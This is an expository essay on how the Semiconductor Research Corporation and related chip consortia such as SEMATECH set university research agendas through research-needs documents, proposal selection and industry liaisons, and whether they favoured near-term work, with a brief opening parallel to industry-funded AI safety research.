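# Industry-set research needs and academic agendas, from chip consortia to AI safety

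## Why chip firms began to fund university research together

In a research consortium, several firms, often competitors, jointly pay for research and share the results. One of the longest-lived is the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit organisation that US chip companies created in 1982 to fund university research. According to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (2021), its members were 22 companies and three government agencies, and more than 100 universities held its research contracts. The member companies pay fees and in return help choose and oversee the research. Professors propose projects that address needs the members have agreed on, and they do the work on their own campuses.

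*Semiconductor Research Corporation* (Logar, Diaz Anadon and Narayanamurti, 2014), a case study based on interviews and SRC's own documents, credits the arrangement with building a robust field of university research and training thousands of graduate students for jobs at the member companies. It is harder to establish whether the arrangement also steered that research towards what the members wanted soonest. The same question now applies to academic research on AI safety, some of which is funded by companies that build AI systems.

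### Who pays for a professor's research

Engineering professors usually have to find money outside the university to run a laboratory. They send a proposal describing a problem, a method and a budget to a government agency, a company or a foundation. Much of the budget pays for people, mainly doctoral students, who work on the project as research assistants and commonly write their theses on it. A research assistantship or traineeship was the main source of support for 61 percent of people who earned engineering doctorates in the United States in 2024. A sponsor that chooses a project therefore also influences which skills a few future engineers learn.

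Most of these sponsors are federal agencies. US universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government supplied 55 percent, the universities themselves about 26 percent, and businesses only 5.4 percent. In electrical engineering, the field closest to chips, the federal share was 73 percent and the business share about 4 percent.

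Business money was a small part of the total in SRC's first years too, at least at one leading university. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technology, reported in *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D* (1985) that industry funded 10 percent of sponsored research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1983. OTA also reported that MIT's faculty valued this money. They argued that without it, the interests of particular federal agencies would have guided most of their research.

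That argument matters for judging SRC because a professor who turns down a consortium's money seldom gains the freedom to choose research topics. The likely alternative is an agency with its own priorities, such as the military services that paid for chip research.

### What rival firms are willing to share

Consortia of competitors generally confine themselves to precompetitive research, whose results rival firms are willing to share because each will build its own products on them. A better way to predict when the wiring inside a chip will fail is a plausible example, because every manufacturer can use it, but the layout of one firm's next processor is not.

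The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *AMTech Comments* (2011), a staff statement to a federal agency planning new manufacturing consortia, describes the rules that make such sharing work. Members jointly address needs that no company would invest in alone. All get nonexclusive rights to the intellectual property, so no member can shut out another. Researchers may publish once they have disclosed any patentable invention. The statement also advises the agency to stop funding work once it moves towards early product development, and to leave that stage to other programmes.

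The line between the two kinds of work depends on the firms as much as on the science. In 1987 the US government and leading chip makers launched SEMATECH, a separate consortium, to improve manufacturing. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) recounts that SEMATECH's members had planned joint projects on their own manufacturing processes. But they were reluctant to show one another the techniques their market success depended on, and in its second year the consortium turned to projects with suppliers of manufacturing equipment instead. So before any professor sees a consortium's agenda, the members have already left out whatever they would rather keep to themselves.

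### Why the firms acted in 1982

The immediate reason was competition from Japan. In the mid-1970s the Japanese government set up the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) Project, a cooperative programme to improve the country's manufacturing of chips for large computers. Five leading electronics companies then took part in a follow-on phase to commercialise the results. The Computer History Museum's *1978*, an account of early research consortia, credits this work with carrying Japan to the lead in memory chips. The Cato Institute puts the Japanese share of the world market in 1981 at 38 percent for chips that stored about 16,000 bits and 70 percent for newer ones that stored about 64,000. American firms still led the chip market as a whole, but they were alarmed that their Japanese rivals were gaining ground and had done so partly by doing research together.

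Research was also growing more expensive. Erich Bloch, an IBM vice-president who became SRC's first chairman, told Congress in 1983 that the work was becoming more complex and capital-intensive, that lead times were getting longer, and that no single company could afford some of it. He estimated that the whole US chip industry spent only 3 to 5 percent of its research and development budget on basic research, or roughly $35 million to $50 million a year. OTA reported that firms trying to keep up with one another often duplicated work, so even that sum bought less than it might have.

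The standard economic explanation for such low spending is that a firm bears the whole cost of a discovery, while competitors who take the product apart and copy it collect some of the benefit. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, applied this reasoning to chips and cited case studies of other industries in which society's return on research averaged about twice the return to the firm that paid.

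Federal money did not clearly make up the shortfall. Webre estimated that federal agencies would spend $400 million to $500 million on semiconductor research in 1987, far more than Bloch's estimate of the firms' own basic research budget. But most of this went to military needs, such as chips that could survive radiation, or to materials that Webre did not expect to displace silicon before the end of the century. Companies focused their manufacturing research on current problems and the next factory. Observers often alleged that research for the years in between went without support. Webre was writing about SEMATECH, five years after SRC's founding, so his study is better evidence about the industry than about what SRC's founders had in mind.

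OTA is the closer source on the founders' motives, and it described much the same worry. The industry feared that its own basic research was shifting towards near-term problems, and that fierce competition and thin profits made long-term work too risky for any one firm. It also saw universities as an underused resource for such work.

### Noyce's commons

The last worry was about the supply of trained people. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel and a leading figure in SRC's creation, compared the industry's supply of research and trained engineers to an overused common pasture. Each herder who adds an animal keeps all the gain, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Every herder therefore has a reason to add another, and eventually the pasture fails. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

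Chip firms drew on the same university engineering departments for talent. A firm that hired a professor away got all of that professor's work, but every firm that might have employed the students the professor would have taught shared the loss. With ten firms of equal size, the hiring firm would bear about a tenth of that loss, so the hire could benefit that firm even if it left the industry worse off. According to OTA, the companies feared that they were "overgrazing" the pool, as both faculty and advanced students left for industry.

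Bobby Inman faced the same problem as an employer. He ran the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that began operating in 1983 and did research with its own staff. Inman made it a rule not to recruit from university faculties, explaining that he could hardly ask universities for more graduates while taking away the people who taught them.

SRC was trying to rebuild a shared resource, not just protect one through restraint of that sort. A firm that pays nothing can still hire the graduates, so SRC gave members things that outsiders lacked, including early access to results, licence rights and better contact with students. It tied each company's fee to its worldwide sales or purchases of chips, with a minimum of $60,000 a year.

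Noyce's comparison is a good argument for paying jointly, but not for letting the funders choose the topics, since a fund with no conditions attached would also have kept professors and students on campus. The argument for letting them choose has to rest on the other motives, chiefly the wish to avoid duplicated work and to get results that the members could use. Yet the founders set up SRC partly because companies had become too preoccupied with near-term problems, and then gave the same companies the main say over what SRC would fund.

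Joint funding could make it easier for chip firms to support long-term research. Firms that share the cost of a long project each carry less of the risk, and rivals who will not pool work close to their products may settle on more distant questions by default. But firms that want quick results may still choose short-term projects when they fund research together. The early record of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) is consistent with that concern. The US Office of Technology Assessment noted that SRC's first projects aimed at commercially relevant results within three to five years, although SRC was also holding workshops on longer-term topics and later added programmes with longer horizons.

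### The first three years

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body, began to organise SRC in 1981, and SRC was incorporated in February 1982. Congress did not relax the antitrust laws for research consortia until 1984, so the founders went ahead without that protection. They did have a federal tax credit for research, which Bloch said had been an important factor in their decision.

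*Academic centers and/as industrial consortia in American microelectronics research* (Mody, 2017) shows that university centres with close ties to the chip industry began to multiply slightly before the first US chip consortia, and for some of the same reasons. In one such venture, MIT's Microsystems Industrial Group, full members paid $250,000 a year for three years, and 18 companies had joined by the time of OTA's report. The faculty devised the projects, and the companies advised them. At SRC, by contrast, board members from industry and a technical advisory board of company representatives set the main areas of research, and universities then competed for contracts.

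SRC's first call for proposals drew 166 submissions from 63 universities, and eight universities received contracts in the first year of operation. The programme then grew quickly, according to OTA's figures for the period.

| Year | SRC budget | Universities with contracts | Researchers and students supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $6 million | 8 (first year of operation) | not given |
| 1983 | $10 million | more than 30 | about 100 researchers, 125 graduate students |
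| 1984 | more than $15 million | 34 (by May) | 125 faculty and research staff, 202 graduate students (by May) |

Membership rose over the same period from 10 companies to 40. About $12 million of the 1984 budget was available for university projects. This was small next to federal spending on chips, but it was between a quarter and a third of what Bloch estimated the industry spent on basic research. That was enough to matter in the few specialities where SRC concentrated its contracts.

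SRC's policy was to spread the contracts widely and include universities that were not yet strong in the field. By January 1985 the money had reached 34 institutions in every region of the country, but Cornell, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together held about 44 percent of the $13.6 million total.

### The costs that OTA foresaw

OTA studied SRC as one of seven new ventures that tied universities to industry, and it listed possible drawbacks of the ventures as a group. It considered any verdict premature when SRC's oldest contracts had run for about two years.

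The first possible drawback was a subtle change in which topics universities studied. OTA asked how they would cover subjects of no direct interest to industry once industry was helping to set research goals. The change could happen in two ways, which call for different evidence. Individual professors might switch to a question that a sponsor preferred. Or a whole field might study fewer kinds of question, without anyone in it feeling pressure, because researchers with the favoured interests got the laboratories and students.

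OTA's second concern was that an institution that plans in periods of three, five or even ten years may overlook problems that need longer, since fundamental advances often take decades. This concern is especially relevant to SRC, whose founders hoped to correct the short horizons of their own companies.

The next issue was secrecy, where OTA saw a direct conflict between companies' habit of protecting what they learn and academics' habit of publishing it. Most universities had so far resisted pressure to restrict access to results, but only after long negotiations over patents and licences. OTA expected the conflict to need settling case by case. A professor's degree of independence under a consortium's contract depends on the outcome of those negotiations.

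The remaining concern was teaching. Well-funded and exciting research might draw professors out of the classroom and students away from other subjects, and university administrators might give the new programmes more than their share of attention. OTA thought it equally possible that better equipment and steadier funding would attract good faculty and students and lead to new courses. SRC had promised to produce more and better-trained engineers, so its effect on education is one measure of whether it met its own aims.

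## How member firms set research needs and choose projects

Whether OTA's fears came true depends partly on how much control SRC's member companies have over what professors study. The members influence research mainly through a research needs document, which lists the problems that university proposals should address. They use this list to choose projects, and their engineers keep advising the professors once the work begins.

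### What counts as a research need

A research need is a technical problem that several member companies want solved, that none can yet solve well enough, and whose solution they are willing to share. It describes an obstacle and sometimes sets a numerical target, but applicants choose the method. For example, the Semiconductor Research Corporation's *2024 Research Needs Document* (2024) for nanomanufacturing lists "Low contact resistance for 2D materials". These materials are crystals one or a few atoms thick, and chip makers hope to build very small transistors from them. Every company that wants to use them faces the same problem, because current has to enter the crystal through a metal contact, and high resistance there slows the transistor and wastes power.

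A product specification describes what one company's product must do, by what date and at what cost. The company's engineers expect to meet it mostly with methods they already have. Lowering contact resistance in one member's next phone processor, on that member's own production line, would not be precompetitive, so it would not belong on the list of research needs.

An industry roadmap covers much more ground than a needs document. In its 2011 comments on new manufacturing consortia, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) described a roadmap as a document in which a consortium or larger industry group sets an agreed target and identifies the technical barriers to reaching it. Those who sign up to a roadmap don't commit to funding work on those barriers. At the time, SRC planned its calls for proposals using the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which more than a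 thousand experts from companies, universities and governments updated every year. It also estimated how far industry and government spending in key areas fell short of what the targets would require.

SRC now works from the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) Roadmap, which it published in 2023. The roadmap sets out research priorities and technical challenges for the whole chip industry, as Hadland explains in *New Roadmap Identifies Critical Semiconductor Research Priorities* (2023). A needs document lists the roadmap problems that members will pay universities to work on, along with any that members add. The nanomanufacturing list has 16 topics with roadmap references and seven without. The *2024 Research Needs Document* (2024) for packaging, the technology that connects and protects finished chips, has a separate table for topics missing from the roadmap.

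SRC has also influenced the industry roadmap. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the ten-year research goals that SRC issued in 1984 continued as the national roadmap of 1994, which became the international one in 1999. So when SRC cited the roadmap as the industry's view, it was citing a document that had grown out of its own goals.

Government funders base their calls for proposals on public aims. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, invited proposals for chip research that would strengthen American leadership and speed up commercialisation, in areas including AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. A group of chip makers would have little reason to pay for all of that. Some calls combine public aims with industry needs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and SRC have jointly supported computing research that also had to fit priorities shared by several federal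 agencies. In another joint programme, on nanoelectronics, each sponsor judged proposals by its own criteria before the two agreed on which to fund together.

### Who writes the list

The members write the needs document as a group and update it periodically. SRC's staff, who work for none of the companies, manage the process. Professors have no vote on the document, so those who want a topic included have to persuade the members. SRC advised in 2011 that organisations receiving a consortium's research money should generally not be members, because they would have a conflict of interest.

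University researchers have the best opportunity to influence research needs before member firms settle their priorities. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) held early workshops where university researchers and company staff discussed longer-term topics, including gallium arsenide, a semiconductor that can switch faster than silicon. Participants started with a broad range of possible needs and agreed on which to put first. *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors* later came out of a workshop that SRC organised with the Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computing researchers.

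The most ambitious of these exercises took place between 2003 and 2005. SRC and NSF organised workshops at which academics, companies and government agencies discussed what might replace CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The industry's trade association ran its own workshops in parallel. Together the workshops produced 13 lines of research, and the first five became the core of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), an SRC programme to find a new kind of switch. Professors helped set this agenda, but because the 13 lines came from industry's own meetings as well as the joint ones, they are weak evidence of what professors could have added against the companies' wishes.

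Professors can also help write the roadmap from which members draw their needs. Two Purdue University professors were vice-chairs for chapters of the 2023 roadmap, according to the news page that carries the university's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026). In 2024 one of them, Ganesh Subbarayan, gave two talks on digital twins, which are computer models that track a real machine or process. The talks were part of a series on subjects that needed more attention in the next edition, and that edition has a new chapter on digital twins, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies Roadmap 2.0 (SRC)*. The talks were at most one reason for the chapter, since the edition had more than 370 contributors and SRC had meanwhile won federal money for a digital-twin institute.

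In some programmes, applicants can influence the agenda through their proposals. JUMP 2.0 is a programme of university centres that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds with industry through SRC. The call named several broad themes, and DARPA and the companies would then choose the centres' final themes according to the merit, relevance and potential impact of the proposals they received (DARPA, 2021). A strong enough proposal could therefore help decide which themes went forward, but only among those the sponsors had already named.

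### From white paper to contract

The Semiconductor Research Corporation's (SRC's) *Logic & Memory Devices (LMD) Call for Research* (2023) shows the usual procedure. Universities in any country could apply for about $150,000 a year per project to study logic and memory devices, the components that compute and store data. Projects were expected to last three years. SRC (2023) put the total available across that year's five programmes at $16.5 million, which would fund about 36 projects at $150,000 a year for three years.

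| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Call for white papers opens | SRC, on behalf of the programme's members |
| 31 May | One-page white papers due | Professors |
| 20 July | Invitations to write full proposals | Members, after reviewing the white papers |
| 17 August | Full proposals due | Invited professors |
| 6 October | Winners hear the result | Members choose; SRC notifies |
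| 1 January 2024 | Projects start | Professors and students |

A white paper is a one-page outline of a proposed project. Applicants had to cite the code of every listed need their work would address. They described their approach, how it would improve on existing work and be useful to member companies, and what they would accomplish in three years. They also gave a yearly budget and the number of students they would support, and named any patents that might prevent members from using the results. A researcher could take part in at most two white papers.

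The one-page format saves effort for both professors and member firms. A professor whose idea does not interest the members has written only a page instead of a full proposal. But one page leaves little room to defend an unfamiliar question, and an applicant who starts with a code from the list has less to explain.

In its 2011 comments, SRC advised new consortia to have technical experts from every funding member, including government agencies, evaluate proposals. Each member should have one vote, and the group should aim for full consensus on every project it chooses. SRC's own practice was more layered. In NRI, senior researchers from the members reviewed the proposals, and then a council of executives made the final funding decisions. Members could also accept only some of the projects in a university centre's proposal.

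Each member has one vote, even though fees, at least in the 1980s, rose with a company's chip business. This prevents the largest firms from buying the agenda outright. If two large members badly want a project and eight smaller ones have no use for it, the project will probably lose, even if the two pay most of the bill. Together with the aim of consensus, the rule favours problems that many members share over an unusual idea with one enthusiastic supporter. NRI made some room for such ideas by funding small projects alongside its large centres, so that a high-risk proposal cost too little for members to fight over.

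According to SRC, settling research needs first helps because companies that have already agreed on specific problems find it easier to agree on proposals. SRC wrote that soliciting and evaluating proposals is then "relatively straightforward". If so, members resolve much of their disagreement while drafting the list of needs, before most applicants start writing proposals.

The same comments recommended three main criteria: relevance to an identified need, technical merit (including whether the team has the skills and equipment), and contribution to a balanced portfolio. Members can judge relevance and merit for each proposal separately, but balance depends on the other candidates. If the four best proposals all address the same contact problem, members may fund two of them and give the remaining money to a somewhat weaker proposal on another need. They can also correct the balance over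 time. NRI started six small three-year projects every year, so 18 ran at once and members could replace a third of them annually.

The 2023 call ranked its criteria differently. Scientific and technical merit came first, followed by the ingenuity, novelty and impact of the research; efforts to bring more students and under-represented groups into the field; support for SRC's environmental goals; and the team's capabilities, cost-effectiveness and realism. Relevance was not among the five, but applicants had to match their project to the needs document before anyone scored it, and SRC said that the number of contracts would depend partly on how well proposals supported the needs. Merit ranked first among proposals that already fitted the list, so its rank does not show that professors could choose their topics freely.

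### A proposal that fits and one that does not

The 2023 call linked to the needs document for logic and memory instead of listing the problems itself. Entries in the following year's nanomanufacturing list vary in how specific they are. The entry on contacts to 2D materials gives a maximum contact resistivity, printed as 10⁻⁹ ohm-cm, although engineers normally use ohm-cm². Another entry calls for a certain type of semiconductor film that is compatible with a chip's upper wiring layers, which manufacturers add last and cannot heat much without damaging what lies beneath. It specifies where the film must go and how it must behave, but not what it should be made from.

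Other entries are much looser. One is to "explore the theoretical limitation" on resistance where metal meets silicon or germanium. Another concerns "the physical and chemical behavior of liquids in highly confined spaces", a topic that would suit a chemistry department. The entry on measurement techniques is the single word "Metrology", with a reference to a table in the roadmap. In the packaging document, most entries are titles of roadmap sections and tables, so an applicant has to read the roadmap to learn what the members want.

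Suppose the logic and memory list had included the contact problem, and an imaginary professor, A, ran a laboratory that grew 2D crystals. A's white paper cites the code for contacts and proposes placing a thin layer of a second metal between the crystal and the wiring. In the first year, two doctoral students will compare six metals on small samples. In the second, they will test the best two on whole wafers, the discs on which manufacturers make chips. In the third, they will check that the contacts survive factory temperatures. A gives the lowest resistance the laboratory has reached, sets a target, and explains how members could try the layer in their own transistors.

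The members' experts invite A to submit a full proposal. One of them doubts that results on small samples will carry over to wafers, so A schedules the wafer tests earlier. Two other teams also proposed work on contacts. The members fund A and one of those teams, and spend the rest of the money on a memory project for balance.

Professor B, also imaginary, works with similar crystals. Some of them become superconducting at very low temperatures when researchers stack two sheets at a slight angle, and B wants to know why. Other physicists may well find the question more interesting than A's project, but it matches no code on the list, and B cannot say how a member company would use the answer. SRC's 2024 nanomanufacturing document allowed proposals on unlisted topics if they addressed challenges in a specified part of the roadmap, but a question about superconductivity near absolute zero would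 probably not qualify.

B could take the question to NSF. Or B could ask how current passes between the stacked sheets, present that as a contact problem, and apply after all. In the second case, the needs document would have changed B's research without the members rejecting anything. A record of accepted and refused proposals would not show this change, so this kind of influence is hard to measure.

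### Direction after the award

Each SRC project has industry liaisons, experts from member companies who stay in close contact with the researchers. In an early version of the role described by OTA, SRC's technical advisory board recommended a mentor for each contract, an engineer or scientist from a member company who could point out important problems or give direct technical help. Member companies could also send employees to work in a university laboratory for three months to a year. Several researchers told OTA they found the yearly reports and reviews helpful and appreciated the lack of bureaucracy in SRC's contracting.

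By 2011, SRC liaisons were responsible for giving researchers prompt feedback, mentoring the students, and passing results to the right people in their own companies. A liaison may also provide samples or access to equipment that no university could afford. For someone like Professor A, a few wafers from a production line could be worth as much as part of the funding.

The 2023 call for proposals required professors to speak with their liaisons by phone or video at least every four to eight weeks, or 20 to 40 times over a three-year project. They also had to deliver the reports promised in their proposals, complete a yearly performance scorecard, and attend annual reviews with their students. At SRC's review meetings, company representatives confer among themselves before giving the researchers feedback. Every year, the members' experts also assess whether each project is progressing satisfactorily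 and is still important to the consortium's goal. A project can therefore lose favour because the companies' priorities have changed, even if the research is going well.

Members intended to renew the 2023 projects annually, so a liaison's company will help decide whether a professor's funding continues the next year. This makes the liaison's suggestions harder to ignore than advice from an engineer at a conference.

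The direction was looser in NRI's university centres, where the work was furthest from any product. SRC expected professors to begin with the plan in their proposal, but they could change course as results came in, stopping some projects and starting others. A committee of lead professors and sponsors' representatives met regularly to discuss such changes. This gave academics a formal part in decisions about the research, which they lacked when members drew up needs or voted on proposals. In smaller projects, professors can at least use the regular calls to tell members about an overlooked problem in time for the next revision of the list of needs.

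### The newest call

SRC has since reorganised its calls. For 2024 it offered $13.8 million through separate programmes, whose topics had to align with the MAPT roadmap (Semiconductor Research Corporation, 2024). In 2025 most of the new money was to come through SMART USA, the digital-twin institute that SRC led with $285 million in federal funding. SMART USA invited proposals for projects starting in January 2026, but the Trump administration cancelled the institute in 2025, according to the trade journalist Mark LaPedus.

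In 2026 SRC launched the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium (SPARC). LaPedus reports that it began with 21 projects and more than $13 million, and that member companies still identified the priorities. Purdue leads five universities in five linked projects that account for $4.05 million, nearly a third of that sum.

The most recent SPARC call, for 2027, had a deadline of 30 June 2026 for concept papers, which replace white papers. Under the terms in Tel Aviv University's *2027 SPARC Solicitation for SRC Projects Program* (2026), projects last three years and receive $150,000 a year, as in 2023. But the call now covers just three broad topics: analogue and mixed-signal chips, advanced packaging, and manufacturing and device technology. A proposal may contain up to three coordinated projects, and SRC wants early-stage work, well before companies would begin development.

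Applicants must also contribute at least 20 percent of the cost, in money or in kind, such as equipment time. In 2023 SRC only encouraged outside contributions. Universities with well-equipped laboratories or other sponsors can meet the new rule more easily, so it may affect who can apply as much as what they propose.

Three broad headings leave professors more room to frame their own questions than a list of coded problems does. But applicants then know less about what the members want, so they may spend longer on ideas that nobody will fund. The members' experts also have more to decide when they compare proposals.

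## Whether the needs favoured near-term problems

In its latest call, SRC asks for early-stage research but funds it for only three years at a time. Whether that makes the programme near-term depends on what "near-term" means. A critic may mean that the contracts are short, that companies expect to use the results soon, or that the research is no longer-term than what the companies do in their own laboratories. Evidence for one of these criticisms often does little to support another.

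### Three meanings of "near-term"

Contract length is the easiest sign of a near-term focus to check, but the least informative. In 2011 the Semiconductor Research Corporation recommended that consortia fund university work for three to five years at a time, roughly the length of a doctorate, with the chance of renewal. It argued that longer contracts would give sponsors too few opportunities to change direction. It used three-year projects even in the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), whose results it did not expect to reach products for more than ten years. A professor whose contract keeps being renewed can work on one question for decades, although having results to show every three years helps secure renewal.

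Time horizon, the expected wait between a project and its use in a product, is closer to what most critics have in mind. In 2011 SRC's Global Research Collaboration programme still had SRC's original horizon of three to five years. Five years can be a long time for a chip firm. In the 1970s a new generation of memory chips arrived about every three years, according to *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), a doctoral thesis that draws on SRC's archives. A memory maker that wanted a result in five years was looking past the next generation to the one after it. The manufacturing consortium SEMATECH worked mainly on technology with a horizon of one to three years, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

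Five years can be a very short time in academic research. Khan notes that researchers had as early as 1962 described limits to how small transistors could get, but manufacturers did not begin to reach many of those limits until the late 1990s. If the only sponsors had been firms that wanted results within five years, the work would have had to wait until the 1990s.

The remaining comparison is with the firms' own research, because SRC's founders worried that their companies had become too preoccupied with the near term. A consortium that merely copied its members' horizons would not have helped, but those horizons changed over time. In 1982 IBM and AT&T still had central laboratories that did basic research. AT&T's Bell Labs changed course after the company's break-up, IBM tied its research more closely to products in the early 1990s, and Texas Instruments closed its central laboratory later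 that decade. Intel and Motorola never had one. A university project with a five-year horizon was therefore less ambitious than some of IBM's own work in 1982, but by 2000 it was more ambitious than most of the members' own research.

### Why members might prefer near problems

Even if every member company sincerely wants long-term research, a vote among them may lean towards near-term problems for three reasons. First, each company pays a yearly fee and has to explain to its finance department what the money bought. Second, the company's engineers have to judge the proposals, and they can assess a better metal contact more confidently than a switch that nobody has built. Third, the longer a result takes to reach a product, the more time outsiders have to read the papers and hire the graduates, so the firms that paid may keep less of the benefit.

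SEMATECH provides some evidence on the fees. For *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), the General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit agency was then called, asked the member companies about their returns. AT&T and Texas Instruments said that 1991 was the first year in which they had at least broken even. Harris and LSI Logic had received less than they expected. Both had been more interested in better manufacturing methods than in helping suppliers develop the next generation of equipment, and LSI Logic left the consortium in 1992. The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) reports that members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation also wanted faster commercial returns than its long-term projects could give.

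Companies did count their returns, sometimes year by year, but AT&T and Texas Instruments stayed in SEMATECH through several years in which they did not break even. SRC's members also got something for their fees even when the research was long-term, because they could hire the students who worked on it as soon as they graduated. Annual fees probably put some pressure on the projects as a whole to look useful, without requiring each one to produce results quickly.

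The claim that members can judge only what they understand has better support, though it needs rewording. After the US industry published its 1994 roadmap, SRC reorganised its research to match the chapters, and professors often cited roadmap problems in grant applications. Khan concludes that the roadmap pulled academic research towards the industry's most pressing, short-term problems. One of his sources is Robert Burger, SRC's longtime chief scientist, who had little reason to invent a criticism of his own organisation.

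Yet the roadmap covered the next 15 years. It projected five more generations of the silicon transistor, and its main omission was anything that might replace that transistor. The 1994 edition did encourage research into "novel devices", but in a section called "Needs Not Addressed", and the 1997 edition barely mentioned the subject. Members were apparently more reluctant to plan for unfamiliar technology than for distant dates.

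That reluctance may also have been sensible. In 1967 IBM began work on a computer built from superconducting switches, which was expected to be faster than silicon and use far less power. When IBM cancelled the project in 1983, technical problems remained and silicon had improved so much that the new switches had lost most of their advantage. A panel of engineers that rejected such a project in 1967 would have looked short-sighted at the time, but the outcome would have supported its decision.

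### Who else benefits from distant research

The argument about non-members is the most theoretical of the three. Suppose that ten equal firms could each gain $3 million from a project that costs $10 million. No firm would pay for it alone. If all ten share the cost, each pays $1 million and nets $2 million. If only eight join, each pays $1.25 million and still nets $1.75 million, even though the other two each gain $3 million without paying. Sharing benefits with outsiders therefore doesn't have to prevent a long-term project if the members make up most of the industry. SEMATECH's members accounted for about 80 percent of US chip manufacturing capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992).

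But each of the eight would do better still by leaving, if the other seven carried on without it. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), review economic models of this problem. In those models, joint research does the most good when firms commit to paying a set amount, and the least when each firm decides how much to put in. SRC fell between the two, because it set fees by a formula but could not stop a company from resigning.

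The evidence on how much outsiders gained comes from SEMATECH and is mixed. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that analysed the chip industry, warned GAO that non-members might get benefits comparable to those of the companies that paid. One study that Flamm and Wang discuss found some sign that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised non-members' share prices. But executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium generally told GAO that their companies had benefited only slightly, if at all. SEMATECH worked mainly on manufacturing equipment, much of it close to use. A better machine can benefit outsiders as soon as its supplier is free to sell it to them, but few companies may be able to use a paper about a distant technology. So it is not clear that members lose more of the benefit to outsiders when research is further from use.

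The economists Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH membership slightly reduced what companies spent on research relative to their sales. They inferred that the consortium mainly spared its members from duplicating work, rather than paying for research that no firm would have done alone. Flamm and Wang dispute this inference, arguing that joint funding of neglected research can also reduce total spending when little of the benefit spreads between firms. The drop in spending is therefore weak evidence that members used the consortium for problems they would have tackled anyway.

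A stronger reason for a company to discount distant research is that it may have left the business by the time the results are ready. According to VLSI Research figures that Khan cites, 29 firms had their own leading-edge chip factories in 2001, and only eight did by 2015. Many companies that paid in 2001 for a manufacturing technique due in 2015 would have had no leading-edge factory in which to use it.

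### SEMATECH's university centres

SEMATECH supported university research as well as equipment. The federal Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected the consortium to strengthen the industry's technology base by working through SRC. SEMATECH's 11 Centers of Excellence did basic research on chip manufacturing at universities and national laboratories. They cost $43 million between 1988 and 1992, or about 4 percent of the $990 million that SEMATECH spent.

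Neither of GAO's 1992 reports describes a shift towards shorter projects at these centres, which would have supported the critics' case. According to the reports, SEMATECH turned to equipment suppliers in 1989 partly because its members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from US companies. The change probably lengthened the wait for some results, since several of the new contracts were for next-generation machines.

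GAO also recorded a disagreement about how soon the research should be usable. DARPA, which supplied the federal half of SEMATECH's budget, planned to stop reserving money for the consortium after fiscal year 1993. It would instead award $80 million a year to the projects that best met military needs, whether they came from SEMATECH, universities or single companies. GAO reported that SEMATECH officials objected because they feared the plan would shift the consortium's research from technologies that companies could use in two or three years to ones that would take ten.

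In this case the industry consortium defended shorter-term research against a government sponsor. That fits the critics' account, although the officials were also defending a budget. The case provides little evidence about the university centres, which were a small part of what was at stake. SEMATECH treated its planned spending by research area for 1993 to 1997 as proprietary, so GAO's reports do not show whether the centres were about to gain or lose funding.

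### Who paid for the longer horizons

The industry came to think that too little money was going to long-term research. After the 1994 roadmap listed the obstacles ahead, SRC and the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned an analysis of the funding needed to overcome them. The analysts found that industry and government together were spending too little on long-term work, and they recommended that universities do much of the missing research. Khan traces SRC's next large programme, the Focus Center Research Program, to this period. An advisory council of government, industry and academic representatives proposed it as SEMATECH's federal funding ended in 1996.

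The new centres were supposed to follow professors' interests more closely than SRC's existing projects did. They stayed largely within silicon technology for much of the next decade, which Khan attributes to inertia and existing incentives. But the planners' aims had also included expanding the universities' capabilities in silicon-related research, according to SSTI's *New Microelectronics Program Being Planned*.

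By 2011 SRC had three semiconductor programmes with different horizons. It gave these figures for the share of each that industry paid:

| Programme | Expected wait until use | Industry's share of funding |
|---|---|---|
| Global Research Collaboration | 3 to 5 years | almost all |
| Focus Center Research Program | 5 to 10 years | 50 to 60 percent |
| Nanoelectronics Research Initiative | more than 10 years | 15 to 30 percent |

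Companies paid a smaller share of the cost when research was further from a product. SRC explained the last row by saying that companies "likely wouldn't join" if they had to contribute more, because the research would seem too distant to justify the cost. It also said that they would not take part seriously if they contributed nothing. SRC was advising a federal agency on how to share costs with industry, so it had some reason to stress the limits of what companies would pay. But it knew its members well, and its explanation is the most direct evidence that they valued distant research less.

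The percentages are a poor measure of the difference, because government agencies also chose how much to contribute, and any increase in their funding reduces the industry share. Suppose members put $4 million into a $20 million programme, which is 20 percent. If an agency adds another $20 million, the members' share falls to 10 percent, although they still pay $4 million.

Industry's share of funding for the Focus Center programme fell, though SRC still presented the programme as long-range. For fiscal year 2004, according to NC State University's *Semiconductor Industry Expands Multi-Million Dollar University Research*, the government paid $10 million of the $29 million cost and industry paid the other two-thirds. By 2011 industry's share was 50 to 60 percent. SRC had also opened its programme with the shortest horizon to companies from outside the United States, which may have made US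 agencies less willing to subsidise that programme, regardless of its horizon.

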